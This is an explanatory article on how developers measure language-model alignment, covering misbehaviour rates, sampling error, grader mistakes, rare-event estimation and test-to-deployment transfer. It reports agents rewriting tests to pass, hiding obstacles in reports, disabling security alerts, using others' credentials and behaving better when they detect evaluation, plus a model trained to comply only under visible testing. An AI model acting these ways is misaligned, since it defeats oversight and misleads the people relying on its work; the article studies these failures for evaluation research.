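# Measuring the alignment of language models, and when tests for misbehaviour predict real use

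## What is being measured when the alignment of a language model is measured?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Companies use these models to build chat assistants and agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, such as running code or searching files. The companies that train these models call a model aligned when it behaves as people intend. A model falls short of this if it deletes files it had no permission to touch or tells a user that a failed test passed.

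Developers measure alignment mainly by running a model many times and counting how often it does such things. In a post of 3 December 2026 describing its own practice, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it wants to know how far people can trust a model to behave as intended "across every situation it might encounter". Nobody can test every situation, so developers test some and infer how the model would behave in the rest. How reliable that inference is depends on exactly what they counted, and understanding that requires knowing how a model arrives at an answer.

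### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given string it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and hands the longer string back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

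P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each time a language model runs on a prompt, it draws one answer from a probability distribution over a vast number of possible answers, so its answer can differ between runs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. At one point in the agent's plan, the next token determines whether it will repair the program or rewrite the test so that the broken program passes. If the probability of rewriting the test is 2%, the agent cheats in one run in fifty on average, although the request is the same every time. A single early token can determine the outcome because every later token depends on it. Once the agent has written the opening of a plan to rewrite the test, the most likely continuation carries out that plan.

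The developer can change these odds without changing the model by adjusting a setting called temperature. The software divides all the scores by the temperature, T, before the softmax, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. In the example, the ratio is 49 to 1. At T = 0.5 it becomes 2,401 to 1, and cheating falls to about 0.04% of runs. At T = 2 it becomes 7 to 1, and cheating rises to 12.5%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so runs barely vary, but the model will still cheat on any prompt where cheating is the more likely choice.

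### The misbehaviour rate

One bad answer shows that a model can go wrong, and one good answer shows hardly anything. The informative quantity is a rate, and defining it takes three ingredients. D is the population of inputs, for instance all the requests that the users of a chat assistant send in a month. C is the configuration, meaning everything around the model that affects its behaviour: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, memory and permissions, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the surrounding software. The grader, g, is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate is then

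r(D, C, g) = the average, over inputs x from D, of the probability that C produces an output that g marks as unwanted.

The choice of D alone can change the result by orders of magnitude. Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.01% of ordinary requests and on 20% of requests written to provoke misbehaviour. If one in a thousand real requests is of the second kind, about 30 replies in 100,000 are bad. A test made up only of provoking requests gives 20,000 in 100,000, more than six hundred times as many. Both figures are correct, each for its own D. When OpenAI published stress tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models in August 2025, it warned that the approach "should not be interpreted as being directly representative of real-world misbehavior".

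Configuration matters in the same way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how much a model reasons before it acts. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, as with the rewritten test above. All the models in the study gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the effect was mixed across environments. A developer who tests a model at low effort and ships it at high effort has therefore not measured the configuration that people will use.

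Graders also make mistakes, and when misbehaviour is rare, their false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 30 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It flags 27 bad replies and about 100 good ones, so the reported rate is about four times too high. A reported rate also needs a stated unit, such as a step or a task. If each step of an agent's work has a 0.1% chance of misbehaviour, independently of the other steps, a task of 100 steps has a chance of about 9.5%.

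For an example of a properly labelled rate, one can turn to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, who tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their population is ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, without temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, or conversations with file attachments. They study only the "Thinking" versions of the models. Their grader is another model, GPT-5 Thinking, which judges only the last reply of each conversation. They state that the rates best represent this filtered slice of traffic, and that the grading procedure may be imperfect. A business that reaches the same model through OpenAI's programming interface is outside the population, and the published rates need not hold for it. (Any rate from a finite sample also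 has a margin of error, which is widest, relative to the rate, when failures are rare.)

No single rate measures alignment as a whole. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the system card, or release safety report, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. According to the card, both models performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Whether that makes them less aligned depends on how much one minds each kind of failure, which measurement can't settle.

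### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A misbehaviour rate depends on both a model's capability, which is what it is able to do, and its propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines as what it "tends to do". A model that cannot write a working exploit will never break into a server, whatever its tendencies, so its rate of zero gives no reason to expect zero from a more capable successor.

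The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of exam results, in which the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability θ:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity such as risk aversion, too much and too little can both cause failure, so the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

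P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Success is likely only when θ, which now stands for the strength of the tendency, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The factor A scales the peak to 1.

Their example is a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference is enough. The share of wrong choices in a test therefore depends on which pots the testers picked as well as on the preference. This is the same problem as with the population D, and it is why Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to the usual practice of reporting one aggregate score per tendency. They instead estimate θ itself, from tasks that come with estimated limits. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks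 they had held back, and adding capability scores improved the predictions further. The evidence comes from easy multiple-choice questions about four mild tendencies, including colour preference and introversion, which the researchers induced on purpose. This setting is quite different from one in which an agent sabotages its owner's work.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for that kind of propensity more directly. The institute places a model in simulated scenarios as a research assistant inside an AI company and observes whether the model sabotages safety research. It also examines models' ability to tell a test from real use separately from their propensity to do so, since a model may be able to spot a test without being inclined to look for one.

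### Three views of what alignment is

People who agree on a misbehaviour rate can still disagree about what it is evidence for, because they mean different things by alignment.

On the behavioural view, alignment is only a pattern of behaviour. The best argument for this view is that a model does harm through its outputs, and outputs are what outsiders can check. Someone who knew the probability of every output for every input and configuration could predict everything the model would do, and a further claim about its "real" goals would not change those predictions. On this view, a well-sampled test measures alignment itself for the population and configuration it covers. Santos-Grueiro (2026) criticises the view in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, but grants that behavioural tests can find concrete failures and set bounds on compliance within the regime they cover. The view is weaker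 beyond that regime. Nobody knows all the probabilities, so to say anything about untested situations, a behaviourist must assume that they resemble the tested ones.

The dispositional view begins from that assumption. It treats alignment as a stable inner goal or disposition, and behaviour as a symptom of it. The view is attractive because a disposition would explain what a model does in situations that nobody has tried, which a list of past rates cannot do. But different dispositions can produce the same record, a problem that Santos-Grueiro formalises. Let θ now stand for a hypothesis about what the model aims at. Each hypothesis implies a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the conversation so far, h, and any clue z about whether a test is under way. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every record that a test could produce, no amount of data from that test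 can tell them apart, even if they differ completely elsewhere. A clean result then supports a whole class of hypotheses, including both "behaves well" and "behaves well when it sees signs of a test".

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverge when the same intent was only implicit. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the result doesn't show how often normal training produces such models. No finite series of tests can prove how a language model, a bridge or an employee will hold up under new conditions. People trust bridges and employees because they have background knowledge about them, but they have little such knowledge about language models.

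Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches a similar position from Aristotle's account of character. She argues that approved outputs are not enough, and that alignment requires evidence that dispositions stay stable under perturbation, unfamiliar inputs and changed incentives. She cites experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers altered internal representations of emotion concepts, which changed the model's rates of blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). Internal states evidently help cause these behaviours, so proponents of the dispositional view can look for evidence in those states as well as in behaviour. On this view, one confirmed bad act can refute the claim that a model is aligned, but a good test record can only raise confidence in it, and firmer conclusions need evidence from inside the model.

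On the system view, alignment is a property of the model, software, users and oversight together. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue for this view using two medical applications built on the same model. One passes a clinician's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies before recommending anything. The risk to the patient differs even though the weights are the same, so no test of the model alone can distinguish the two applications.

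They also tested three models under four sets of surrounding instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders, who did not know which instructions applied, scored how well each reply helped the user to check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 when the instructions asked for such help, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. The experiment is small, with about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, and helping users to check an answer is narrower than alignment. Still, it shows that a developer cannot assume a fix that worked on one model will work on another.

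The natural objection to the system view is that tests of bare models are cheap to run, repeatable and comparable between companies, whereas every application is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the value of comparison and propose testing all models within the same fixed scaffolding. This makes models easier to compare, but the standard scaffold is not an application anyone uses. On a strict reading of the system view, a measurement applies only to one configuration with its own users, and a developer who changes either has to measure again.

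In practice, the same number can be used under all three views. The behavioural view defines the rate, the system view requires D and C to describe the real application, and the dispositional view gives a reason not to assume that the result holds in situations unlike those in D.

### Three kinds of evidence

In its December post, OpenAI sorts its measurements into static evaluations, observation of training and use, and adversarial auditing. The three types differ mainly in where their inputs come from.

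A static evaluation is a fixed set of tasks and scoring criteria that OpenAI runs on successive generations of models. The ones for GPT-6.2 test, among other things, whether agents bypass an explicit denial, conceal obstacles from the user, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks and criteria stay the same, a change in the score suggests that the model has changed, so static evaluations are good at catching regressions. But they were built to elicit failures that were already known. A model may also recognise the test and adjust its behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want, which can raise or lower the measured failure rate. OpenAI also notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

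Observation uses inputs from real work. OpenAI tracks automatic flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. It also monitors the agents that its own staff use. One of these agents disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. A test author would have been unlikely to think of this misreading. OpenAI lists considerable limits to observation. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done without them, and OpenAI's researchers may use models differently from other people. To make comparisons easier, OpenAI also has different models continue the same set of past conversations,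 though simulated tool responses can reveal that the setting is artificial.

In adversarial auditing, OpenAI gives auditor agents a large computing budget to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors alter the task or the environment, watch the response and adapt the next attempt. They look for inputs where the probability of misbehaviour is high, rather than averaging over a population of inputs. They have found serious failures, such as models that used other people's credentials to finish a task. A finding like this proves that a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in real use, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* points out in a summary of the post. What the auditors find also depends on their methods, access and resources. OpenAI turns validated findings into new static evaluations, which it runs routinely on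 later models.

### What it means for a result to transfer

A test result transfers to the extent that it holds in deployment, when the model is used by real users or on real work. After each release, Williams and colleagues check whether their predicted rates were close to the real ones, whether each kind of misbehaviour became more or less common as predicted, and whether their list missed any important kind. One can also check whether a test ranks several models in the same order, from better to worse, as their behaviour in deployment does.

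The rate is the most demanding grade, because a test that gets every rate nearly right will mostly get the direction of change and the ranking right too, except where the real differences are smaller than the error. A test can get the direction or the ranking right and still get the rates wrong. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety evaluation and in comparable situations from production (deployment). All six did worse in the evaluation, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The evaluation therefore failed to estimate the rate, but OpenAI reports that models which scored better on it also tended to do better in production, so it predicted the ranking in part. This result is tentative because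 it rests on six models and an approximate matching of cases.

A test can measure two models accurately and still rank them in the wrong order for real use. The invented model described earlier misbehaves on 0.01% of ordinary requests and 20% of provoking ones. Suppose a second model misbehaves on 0.05% and 5%. In a test of provoking requests, the second model misbehaves a quarter as often as the first. But in real use, if one request in a thousand is provoking, it produces about 55 bad replies per 100,000, while the first produces about 30.

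How well test results must transfer to real use depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two models needs only a reliable ranking. A company deciding whether to replace a model with its successor needs to know whether misbehaviour will rise or fall, and one deciding how many people to hire to review flagged replies needs to know how often it will happen.

Coverage of the kinds of failure differs from the rest because measuring known failures more precisely does not make up for omitting another kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and added monitoring.

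## How much can a limited number of samples show about rare misbehaviour?

A language model draws its answers at random, so the next answer could always be a bad one, but testers can still measure its alignment by estimating how often it misbehaves. Doctors can likewise estimate how many patients in every thousand a drug harms, even though nobody can predict which ones. A sample cannot show that the rate is zero, because a model that misbehaves once in a billion answers will almost always produce the same test record as one that never misbehaves. A tester can only show that the rate probably lies below some limit, which depends on the size of the test.

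*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are drawn at random from a larger, unseen population. The calculations below make the same assumption. It is sound when testers sample real traffic at random, but much less so when they write the questions themselves.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely, and the usual threshold is 5%. The highest value of p that survives solves

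(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects they have not yet seen. The plan for one drug-safety study, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, called for 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

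A developer who runs 3,000 clean trials can likewise rule out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If people then use the model ten million times, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 failures. The real number may be far smaller, because 0.1% is only the highest rate consistent with the trials at this level of confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/n, or 0.15%. Lowering the 95% limit to one in a million requires three million clean trials.

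The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a report of zero events. If a grader catches only a fraction s of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that graded the work of agents that handled transactions in production. The model flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and it recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. If a grader caught a fifth of all failures, 3,000 trials without a flag would rule out only rates above 0.5%.

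A test result with only a few failures also needs careful interpretation. The usual margin of error, which Miller recommends for large evaluations, relies on the central limit theorem and assumes the average score follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method with fewer than a few hundred data points. When failures are rare, even a thousand can be too few. For 2 failures in 1,000 trials, the bell curve gives a 95% interval from −0.08% to 0.48%, although a rate cannot be negative. An exact calculation gives roughly 0.02% to 0.72%. With no failures, the bell-curve margin shrinks to zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. In their forecasts for OpenAI's models, Williams and colleagues avoid zeros by adding half a failure to each count and one trial to each total. For 0 failures in 3,000 trials, this gives a best guess of about 0.017%,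 well below the 0.1% limit.

### How small risks add up

If a prompt fails with probability p each time someone sends it, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. The rule of three gives the 300 directly, as 3 divided by the 1% failure rate. By the same calculation, a failure that is unlikely to appear in a test of 3,000 samples can be nearly certain to appear in ten million uses.

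Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it takes only one answer to each request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around safety training. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had done so at least once for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B started at 1.6%, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, but reached only 63.9%.

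Some of this rise may come from the grader, which was also a model. A request counted if even one of its answers was flagged, so the grader's mistakes accumulated along with the model's. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the same formula gives at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. The experiment also switched from the most probable answer to random draws at temperature 1. Even so, the experiment shows that one refusal is weak evidence about the next attempt.

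In real use, people send a model many different prompts. If it fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ, the chance that it fails at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that this chance can be high even when the model is unlikely to fail on any single prompt. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can therefore get them by asking often enough, without finding a reliable jailbreak.

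### Why repeated answers to one prompt count for less

Sampling one prompt many times gives a good estimate of how often that prompt fails, but little information about other prompts. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. Two prompts fail every time and the other 98 never do. The failure rate is 2% of 10,000 answers, and a formula that treats all the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. But the tester sampled only 100 prompts, and a different random set could have included no failing prompts, or five. The correct standard error, based on 100 prompts, is 1.4 percentage points, ten times as large.

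Miller's remedy is to calculate the error by cluster, a cluster being a group of related results, here all the answers to one prompt. For each cluster, the tester adds up how far its scores lie from the overall average, then squares the sum:

standard error ≈ (1/N) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ over answers of (score − average))² )

N is the total number of answers. In the example, each bad prompt contributes (100 × 0.98)² = 9,604 and each good one contributes (100 × −0.02)² = 4. These add up to 19,600 across all the prompts. The square root is 140, and dividing by 10,000 gives a standard error of 1.4%. When scores within a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative deviations largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

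Clusters also arise when different questions share a source. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary standard error (1.34 against 0.44 points). On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Testers should also treat prompts as a cluster when they generate them from one template or by rewording one request.

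Clustering also affects tests that find no misbehaviour. If 3,000 clean answers come from only 30 independent prompts, then by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the prompts in the population could still reliably cause misbehaviour.

More answers per prompt do help, up to a point. With n prompts and K answers to each, Miller's analysis gives

variance of the estimated rate = (V + W/K) / n

where V measures how much prompts differ from one another and W how much answers to the same prompt vary. Raising K shrinks only W/K. In Miller's example, where the prompts' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. If a new prompt costs no more than a repeat, the best use of a fixed budget is one answer to each of as many prompts as possible. Repeats are worth paying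 for when prompts are scarce, or when the tester wants to know how risky a particular prompt is.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to steady the results, because this changes the behaviour under study and can make results vary more between prompts. To compare two models, he recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out.

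### When false alarms outnumber failures

The grader in the earlier example catches 90% of bad replies (its sensitivity) and passes 99.9% of good ones (its specificity). It overstated a rate of 30 bad replies in 100,000 about fourfold, and its mistakes matter more as misbehaviour gets rarer. With only 10 bad replies in 100,000, it flags about 109 replies, about 100 of them wrongly.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the same grader can overstate low rates of misbehaviour and understate high ones. For the grader in this example, false alarms and misses balance when about 1% of replies are bad. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber misses. If a developer reduced a model's misbehaviour from 5% to 0.01%, the raw figure would go from slightly too low to ten times too high.

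If the grader's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the bias:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the flagged rate is 0.109%, and the formula returns the correct 0.01%. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the specificity can cause a large error in the result. If the tester believes the specificity is 99.91%, the estimate doubles to about 0.021%, and at 99.89% it becomes negative. To estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label roughly 380,000 good replies by hand.

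Actual calibration sets are far smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar, and the researchers checked it on 164 labelled pairs. It correctly identified 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so any flagged share below 3.2% was corrected to zero. That was adequate for their question but would be useless for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. The researchers handled the uncertainty well by resampling both the papers and the grader's error rates 10,000 times, so their intervals reflected both clustering and grader error. Weak graders increase the uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If that quantity falls from 0.9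 to 0.3, the variance rises ninefold.

For rare failures, it usually takes less work to have people read everything the grader flags. In the example, reading the 109 flagged replies confirms 9 real cases, and dividing 9 by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives an estimated total of 10. Missed failures are harder to find, because only one bad reply remains among the nearly 99,900 unflagged ones and a random sample is unlikely to include it. Testers can estimate sensitivity using known bad replies, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones that occur naturally.

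### Estimating rates too low to observe

Testing three million answers to bound one risk is often too expensive, so researchers have borrowed methods from engineering and finance for estimating the probability of events they rarely or never see.

One of these is importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample from this altered model and weight each harmful answer y by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

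estimated risk = average of [1 if y is harmful, else 0] × P_original(y | x) / P_altered(y | x)

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely under the altered model. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. In the study's tests, the method matched direct estimates from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

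The researchers then asked Grok-3 to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. For "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. For the worst rewording, "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 28%. Even a precise estimate for one wording can therefore be far from the rate for a similar wording. The smallest estimates are also the least certain, because 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm a rate of one in eight million. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the study covered only single replies from models that do not reason before they answer.

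In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model rather than an altered one. It writes many answers in parallel, and the method regularly shifts effort towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. Such methods split an improbable event into likelier steps. An outcome with a chance of one in a billion might consist of nine steps, each with a chance of one in ten given the step before, and a modest sample is enough to estimate the chance of each step. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

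Rare failures can also come from unusual inputs. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, estimates how often random inputs lead a model that always picks its most probable token to output one particular token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, worked on the same problem with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero, which is the most dangerous kind of error. A method that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which splits the event into steps, was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. The overestimating method did better when underestimates were penalised much more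 heavily. These models had only one, two or four layers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on commercial systems.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even for a prompt that has never produced the behaviour, and the few prompts with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk in deployment.

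The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods and market crashes, suggests that for many distributions, once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of prompts above it falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to prompts too rare to appear there.

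Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each fail with a probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so it has been multiplied by two thirds. On a straight line, it is multiplied by two thirds again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast failure probability is then about 0.2% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts and about 1.7%, or one failure in 60 tries, for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. This forecast could be made from a test of 1,000 prompts that produced no failures.

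To check such forecasts, the team generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

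The team also varied the system prompt and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted maximum probability was off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does as an agent.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve, and one unusual prompt among them can change the line's slope. For most of the chemical and biological tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because sampling and grading whole answers would have cost too much. Angell and colleagues' estimates could supply the missing probabilities for whole answers. No test covered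 more than a thousandfold increase in scale, while a popular model receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has tested this.

### A proof about worst-case prompts

Forecasts like these concern prompts that people happen to send. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, there must be some prompt that makes a well-behaved model behave badly.

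They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem has three conditions:

- The weight α of the ill-behaved part is greater than zero, however small.
- The average score of that part stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
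- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average when one takes the logarithm of the ratio.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof works like updating a belief. Before any prompt, the odds of the ill-behaved part are α to 1 − α. Each sentence typical of that part multiplies the odds by about e^β, so a short run of them can overcome a very small α. With α at one in a hundred million, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, about five sentences are enough, and making α a thousand times smaller raises that number by less than two.

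To test the mechanism, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with the copy's text. The original stopped behaving well after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. An aligning system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The copy is only a stand-in for P₋, since nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model.

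The theorem assumes that the model contains a component that behaves badly under every prompt and never comes to resemble the good component. This is a stronger condition than being able to produce any bad sentence, which every model can do in principle because a softmax gives every token some probability. Whether real models contain such components is an open question. The proof also assumes that the model has fixed weights and receives the whole prompt, so it doesn't cover an application that blocks suspicious inputs or limits their length.

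Even when its conditions hold, the theorem does not give the average misbehaviour rate. It guarantees that a bad prompt exists, but the rate also depends on how often people send such prompts. The harm may be negligible if one user in a billion writes those five sentences, but large if attackers share them online. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ would work, but ordinary users do not draw their prompts from P₋. A model can therefore have a low measured misbehaviour rate and still be successfully attacked.

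*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest gain in average reward that alignment training can achieve for a given departure from the original model, where reward measures how well answers match human preferences. In the paper's tests on safety and summarisation, the simple method of generating several answers and keeping the best came close to this limit. A model at the limit could still misbehave on prompts of the kind that Wolf and colleagues describe, because a model can have a high average reward and still answer rare inputs very badly.

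## Why does the same model misbehave at different rates in different settings?

A model's misbehaviour rate can differ between a test and real use even if it responds to any given prompt the same way in both, because the two contain different mixtures of prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a test are adversarial (written to provoke misbehaviour) and the other half are ordinary. If the model fails on 4% of the adversarial prompts and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, it fails on about 2% of the test. If only one prompt in a thousand is adversarial in real use, the model fails on about 0.014% of real prompts.

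| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share of test | Failures per 100,000 test prompts | Share of real use | Failures per 100,000 real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4% | 50% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 50% | 5 | 99.9% | 10 |
| Total | | | 2,005 | | 14 |

A developer can convert the first total into the second by reweighting, as pollsters do when too few young people answer a survey:

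real rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r is the failure rate on one kind of prompt, and each w is that kind's share of real use. Here the sum is 0.001 × 4% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or about 0.014%.

Reweighting also changes which half of the test matters more. Ordinary prompts cause 5 of the 2,005 failures in the test but 10 of the 14 in real use, and a test of normal size gives a poor estimate of their failure rate. With 500 prompts of each kind, the developer would expect about 20 failures on the adversarial prompts and probably none on the ordinary ones. By the rule of three, no failures in 500 ordinary prompts would rule out only failure rates above 0.6% (with 95% confidence), so the total in real use could still be as high as about 600 in 100,000. Testing tens of thousands of ordinary prompts would narrow this range, but adding adversarial prompts would barely help.

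The developer also needs to know what share of real prompts each type makes up. If 1% of real prompts were adversarial instead of 0.1%, the overall rate of misbehaviour would be about 50 in 100,000.

### When reweighting gives the right answer

The calculation recovers the real rate if four conditions hold:

- The test includes every kind of input that occurs in real use.
- The model behaves the same way on each kind of input in both settings.
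- The configuration is the same in both.
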